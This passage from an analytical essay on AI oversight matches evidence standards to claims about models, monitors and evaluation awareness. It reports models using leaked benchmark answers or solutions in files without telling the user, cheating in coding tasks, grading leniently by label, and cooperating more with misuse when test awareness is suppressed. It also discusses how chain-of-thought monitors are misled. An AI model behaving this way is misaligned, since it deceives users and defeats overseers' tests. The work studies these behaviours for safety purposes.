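The courts in the copyright cases could leave counterfactuals aside because the legal question was about copying. Other overseers, such as auditors, regulators and developers' own safety teams, need a definition that fits what they plan to do with the answer. The table covers six claims they often make.

| Claim | Definition it needs | Evidence that would support it | Mistake if we substitute another definition |
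|---|---|---|---|
| This input affected these decisions | Counterfactual | Many decisions with and without the input, plus a control edit of similar size | A probe finds the input inside the model, and we report an effect on decisions that may not exist |
| This single decision rested on this input | Causal | A rerun of that decision with the input changed and any backup held as it was | Deleting the input changes nothing because a backup takes over, and we clear an input that produced the decision |
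| The system does not act on a protected attribute, even an inferred one | Mechanistic | A search for internal proxies, and tests of whether anything later depends on them | Outcomes are equal across groups, and we miss an inference that other factors mask |
| A monitor reading the chain of thought would notice reliance on this input | Counterfactual, to label the test cases | The monitor's accuracy on new cases, compared with simple rules that ignore the chain of thought | We find the input's influence inside the model and assume that a reader of the text can see it |
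| The model did not train on the test questions | Membership | Training records, a search for near-copies, and strings planted in the test | Removing the questions would hardly change the score, so we conclude that they were never in the data |
| The model would behave the same if it did not think this was a test | Counterfactual, applied to an internal state | Behaviour with and without the model's awareness of the test, plus a check that the awareness really fell | A probe finds awareness of the test, and we conclude that it changed the behaviour |

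Claims about many decisions are the easiest to support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade records of an AI system behaving badly, and told it either that an instance of Claude had produced the record or that another leading model had. On average, the same record scored about 0.1 points higher out of 10 when it was attributed to Claude. Only the label differed, so the label affected the grades, though very little. We can't tell from the average whether the label explains any one lenient grade.

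For a single decision, the right definition depends on what the person wants to know. The imaginary bank rejected Alice without looking at her bad credit. If she asks whether she would have got the loan as a man, the answer is no, and the counterfactual definition is enough. If she asks why the bank rejected her, she needs the causal definition, which identifies her sex as the reason.

People usually ask whether a model trained on the test questions because they want to know whether its score reflects ability. Membership can't settle that alone, because a model can also find the answers during the test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories that a search can turn up. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model recognised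 the test and decrypted the answers. In a separate Anthropic test of coding tasks, the files the model could open contained the solution, and 70.1% of the time Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user. A developer could therefore truthfully say that a model never trained on the questions, even though its score came from leaked answers. The claim about ability needs a counterfactual test, in which the model answers the same questions without access to the leak.

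### Showing use is easier than showing non-use

Three of the six claims are negative: the system does not act on an attribute, the model did not train on certain questions, and awareness of a test does not change the model's behaviour. These are much harder to support than claims of use.

An auditor can show that a model used a piece of information with one well-controlled contrast, such as a decision that changes when only the applicant's sex is changed. To show non-use in the same way, the auditor has to try every relevant change in every relevant setting. Suppose a form has 30 yes-or-no fields, one of which gives the applicant's sex. There are more than 500 million ways to fill in the other 29, and sex might matter in only one of them.

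Sampling supports a weaker claim. If an auditor draws 10,000 real applications at random, changes the sex on each and sees no decision change, they can be 95% confident that this edit would change fewer than about 0.03% of such decisions. That may be enough for a regulator. But the figure applies only to this edit and to applications like these, and the sample could easily miss a rare trigger. If sex matters only when a certain phrase appears, and one application in 100,000 contains the phrase, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including at least one such application.

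The alternative is to know the mechanism. If a short program never reads a field and has no other information related to it, an auditor can rule out use of the field without testing millions of forms. A language model may infer the attribute from the rest of its prompt even after the field is removed, so the third claim needs a search for proxies. The auditor has to find every route by which the information could reach the output, and failing to find a route doesn't show that none exists.

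*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) evaluates edits to the internal states of models that use software tools, and either admits or declines the claim that an edit repairs a fault. Declining a claim means that the evidence from the stated protocol is insufficient to support it, not that the edit can't work.

The asymmetry has a limit, because a contrast can also wrongly suggest that a model used a piece of information. Yang and colleagues' paraphrases showed that an auditor has to compare the effect of swapping the patient's sex with the effects of other edits before concluding that the model is sensitive to sex in particular.

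### Internal evidence without a working monitor

An overseer may want to use evidence about a model's internals to infer that a monitor will work, or to treat a good monitor as evidence that somebody understands the model. Li and colleagues challenge each inference with a study.

Their security study used 200 tasks in which DeepSeek-14B had to decide whether a piece of code had a vulnerability, what kind it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. They fed the model's reasoning back through it, averaged the activations over at most 256 tokens, and trained probes to detect three steps in the reasoning, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. But classifiers given only the words did about as well, so the probes may have detected only that the model was reading those words.

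An intervention gave somewhat better evidence. While the model worked on 59 tasks, the researchers held its activations along one direction at their average value. Their probe used this direction to detect that the model had identified a vulnerability. The verdict changed in 15 tasks, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions, so much of the effect could come from disturbing the model in any direction. The step itself disappeared from 13 of the 27 responses that had contained it. The p-values were 0.051 for the verdicts and 0.034 for the step, without correction for multiple tests, and only 36 of the 59 tasks gave a readable verdict both with and without the intervention. The direction probably influences the answer, but the experiment was small.

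The researchers then had a jury of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1, label each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The table compares the jury's labels with those of a team member who knew security analysis. It also includes two other models that did the same tasks.

| Model that wrote the analysis | Analyses scored | Accuracy of always saying "correct" | Jury's accuracy with three labels | Jury's accuracy on correct or not |
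|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 59 | 53% | 42% | 66% |
| QwQ-32B | 54 | 65% | 56% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 62% | 55% | 66% |

With three labels, the jury did worse than someone who called every analysis correct. Of the 34 incorrect analyses, it labelled only 4 incorrect and 27 partially correct. In one task, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, but the memory is sufficient because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

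A second expert, who saw exactly what the jury saw, agreed moderately well with the first, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury scored about 0.15 with either expert. So the jury probably failed because it judged the material badly, not because it lacked material.

Still, this is weak evidence about monitors in general, because the researchers deliberately included more cases that monitors get wrong than a random sample would have. When the jury only had to decide whether an analysis was correct, it beat the baseline slightly, but not significantly. A mixed jury from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached 71% on the same question for DeepSeek-14B and 81% for QwQ-32B, well above the baselines. That comparison was exploratory, and the Google model gave a usable vote in only about a quarter to a third of cases.

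The study's probes and intervention concern whether the reasoning identifies a vulnerability, while the jury had to judge whether the analysis was right. A monitor could spot every step that identifies a vulnerability, as the classifiers that read only the words nearly did, and still know too little about code to judge whether the analysis is right. The study supports the warning that internal evidence doesn't validate a monitor, but it doesn't test whether a monitor can notice when a model relies on a particular input.

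### A perfect monitor without a known mechanism

The authority-hint study, which includes the Pope Urban question, comes closer to that test. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-14B on 398 exam questions. When the prompt said a professor endorsed a wrong option, the model chose that option on 112 questions, 48 of which it had answered correctly without the endorsement.

A GPT-5.4 monitor then read the question, the chain of thought, the final answer and the correct answer, and judged whether the endorsement had changed the model's answer. It was right on all 22 cases, 11 changed and 11 unchanged (95% confidence interval for accuracy 84.6% to 100%). But a rule that uses only the final answer is also right on all 22, because the model gave the professor's answer in every changed case and the correct answer in every unchanged one. The result doesn't show that reading the chain of thought helped.

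A harder test would include cases like case 2, in which the model gives the professor's answer but would have given it anyway. Some of the other 64 questions on which the model chose the endorsed option may be like this. The answer-only rule would count all 64 as influenced, so a monitor that gets useful information from the reasoning could be more accurate than the rule on these questions.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives another reason to test monitors without the answer key. It tested seven monitors on 237 physics solutions written by models, giving them the correct answer, a false answer presented as correct, or no answer. When the false answer matched a flawed solution's conclusion, the monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the correct answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given none. When the false answer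 contradicted a sound solution, they flagged it 58 points more often. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, they identified a step in the middle of the reasoning as the error. A monitor's detailed criticism of an argument can evidently come from a mismatch between the argument's conclusion and the answer the monitor was given.

Li and colleagues also tried to locate the professor's influence in the network. They patched activations from the run without the endorsement into the run with it and measured restoration, the share of the lost preference for the correct answer that came back. A place that carries the influence should show more restoration in changed cases than in unchanged ones.

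Of the seven searches, only a scan of six layers and 24 token positions found such a difference, in 33 changed cases and 33 controls. The best of 144 places will often look good by chance, and the effect disappeared when the researchers patched the selected places together or tested them on cases outside the sample. The researchers leave open whether a compact mechanism exists. The influence may be spread across the network, or their methods may be too weak. The changed cases and controls also differed in how much preference there was to restore, which makes them hard to compare.

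About 73% of the selected chains of thought mentioned the professor as a consideration, apparently 22 of the 30 with a clear label. Only nine of those 30 came from changed cases. If that count is right, at least 13 of the 21 from unchanged cases also mentioned the professor, and a monitor that flagged every mention would have raised a false alarm on each of them.

### The licensing statement

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing a chain of thought should attach a short licensing statement. ("Licensing" here has nothing to do with copyright. It means that the evidence entitles someone to a conclusion.) The statement gives:

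- the property claimed, how the author defines it, and the models and cases it covers;
- what the author examined, whether internal activations, the raw chain of thought, a summary of it, or the explanation that users see;
- each link between that evidence and the claim, marked as supported, unsupported or assumed.

The evidence justifies a conclusion if every link the conclusion requires is supported, but not if any link is unsupported. If some links are assumed and the rest are supported, the conclusion is justified only on the condition that the assumptions hold, and the author should explain how to test them.

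Their example is a university that wants to know whether DeepSeek-14B, used as a tutor, defers to misleading claims of authority.

| Link | Status | Conclusion that needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to its chain of thought | Unsupported, because neither the mentions nor the patching show that the text matches the computation | Show students the chain of thought as an account of how the tutor reached its answer | Not licensed |
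| From the chain of thought to the answer | Assumed, because nobody tested it | Treat the answer as based on the stated reasoning | Conditionally licensed |
| From the text and the answer to the monitor's verdict | Supported by 22 correct verdicts out of 22 | Use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases | Licensed |

The format would prevent several of the substitutions in the table of claims, because the author has to name the link each conclusion relies on. However, "unsupported" covers inconclusive tests as well as negative ones, so a company that runs an inconclusive test loses its licence when it could have kept a conditional one by not testing. A separate status for inconclusive results would remove this incentive to avoid testing.

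The statement should also specify what "swayed" means and which contrast defines it. In this study, it means that the model switched from the correct answer to the professor's when the researchers added the endorsement. The conclusion about the monitor doesn't extend to a tutor that copies a professor who is right. It also isn't much use to a university without an answer key, because the monitor had one.

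### Would the model behave the same outside a test?

Safety tests are informative only if the model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. To find out whether behaviour depends on it, researchers can find a direction in the activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, push the activations away from "test", and see what changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that suppressing the awareness sometimes led to more misaligned responses.

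Anthropic repeated the experiment for the February 2026 system card of Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi quotes the main result in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system's operator, while effects on other tests were limited. The card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar pattern. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made that model more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with suppression, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it.

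These experiments test the mechanistic definition by changing an internal state and checking whether later computation, and therefore behaviour, changes as a result. The claim in the table is a counterfactual about what the model would do if it took the situation to be real. The experiments support a conclusion about that claim only if the altered state resembles the model's state in ordinary use.

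Anthropic gave two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model might help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Or wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this when a real user makes a suspicious request. In the second case, the model acts on its awareness of tests, but the tests still predict its behaviour correctly. An overseer could compare the two interpretations by checking whether the same representation is active when real users make suspicious requests.

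The suppression also has to work. Thezvi notes that steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test but may have had little impact on awareness it didn't mention. If that awareness remained, the small change in behaviour is weak evidence of how the model would behave without it. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* checks the method on a model whose ordinary behaviour is known, because it was trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code in tests but not in ordinary use. Steering made it behave in tests as it did in ordinary use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates directions for recognising a test from directions for acting on that recognition. Steering along a recognition direction made a model behave more as it did in tests, without a matching rise in how often it mentioned them.

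The choice of contrast matters here as much as it does with hints. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness in a Llama-based model with 49 billion parameters left its self-preservation bias almost unchanged, while inducing awareness lowered the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. Only 0.8% of the model's normal responses contained words that indicated awareness, so there may have been little to suppress. An auditor who tested only suppression could have concluded that awareness doesn't affect this model's bias.

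Prompts raise the same problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that writes a certain marker more often when its prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, presumably because a company can also evaluate a deployed model.

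In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tried the opposite intervention on two newer models, using a coding environment that offers a tempting way to cheat. Adding "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one sentence in one environment. If the result holds up, though, it is enough to refute the claim that Fable 5.2 always behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. The sentence might also work as a warning to behave well. A control sentence about good conduct that doesn't mention a benchmark could check this.

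Anthropic's more recent cards rely heavily on reading the model's internal states. For Mythos 5.1, an investigator model examined a long simulated conversation in which Mythos 5.1 gave sensible support to a dependent user. The investigator used a tool that translates activations into English, and the translations described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. This suggests that Mythos 5.1 encoded the idea of a test, but not that it would have treated the user worse otherwise. The activations also came from an early version of the model.

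According to the card for Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that the internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card barely estimates how awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. This is a good objection, because the judge's finding is a hypothesis about mechanism that only an intervention can test. An overseer can't infer from the 43% how often the choice would have been different without that awareness, let alone how often it would have been worse.

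The effect of recognising a scenario as artificial can differ in direction from one test to another. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes Google DeepMind researchers who found that Gemini didn't reliably behave better when it recognised this, and that it behaved unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise. Opposite effects could cancel out in an average, so an overseer should report the effect for each kind of scenario separately.

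### Is prediction enough?

Someone could object that overseers don't need a definition of use, because any reliable predictor of harmful or wrong outputs would be enough. According to Li and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues hold a similar view about monitors that watch a model while it works. On this view, the monitor has to be able to detect the behaviour, but the chain of thought doesn't have to describe the computation faithfully.

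An overseer doesn't need to know which information a model used if the overseer can check the outcome independently, acts only on the output, and faces cases like those already tested. For example, a company that scans generated code for vulnerabilities can run each reported attack to see whether it works. If the scanner keeps finding vulnerabilities, the company can block the code without knowing which part of the prompt led the model to write it. The same applies to a filter that stops a model from revealing passwords, since a revealed password is harmful whether it came from the prompt or from training.

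To measure how well a monitor detects answers that relied on a professor, researchers first have to decide what counts as relying on one, and better prediction won't settle that. If a model copies a professor's correct answer, the monitor should ignore it under counterfactual labels but flag it under causal labels.

It also fails when conditions change. The rule based only on the final answer made no errors on Li and colleagues' 22 cases because the professor was always wrong. If the professors were usually right, the rule would flag most of the model's independent correct answers. The two models in case 2 give the same answer when the professor is right, so an overseer can't tell from past performance which one will follow the professor's next mistake. More test cases would help only if the professor were wrong in some of them, and to know to add such cases, an overseer would need some idea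 of what information the model uses.

A good predictor also doesn't show an overseer what to change. Lewis's barometer predicts a storm, but holding its needle still won't prevent one. If a probe predicts which applicants a model will reject, a developer who wants fairer decisions still needs to know whether changing what the probe reads would change the decisions.

Test awareness is the hardest case for the objection. An overseer who uses test results to predict behaviour in ordinary use assumes that the model behaves the same way in both. When misconduct is common and easy to recognise, they can check the prediction against records of ordinary use. When misconduct is rare or well hidden, or the model hasn't been released, there is little or nothing to check against. The overseer then has to find out whether the model acts on signs that it is being tested.
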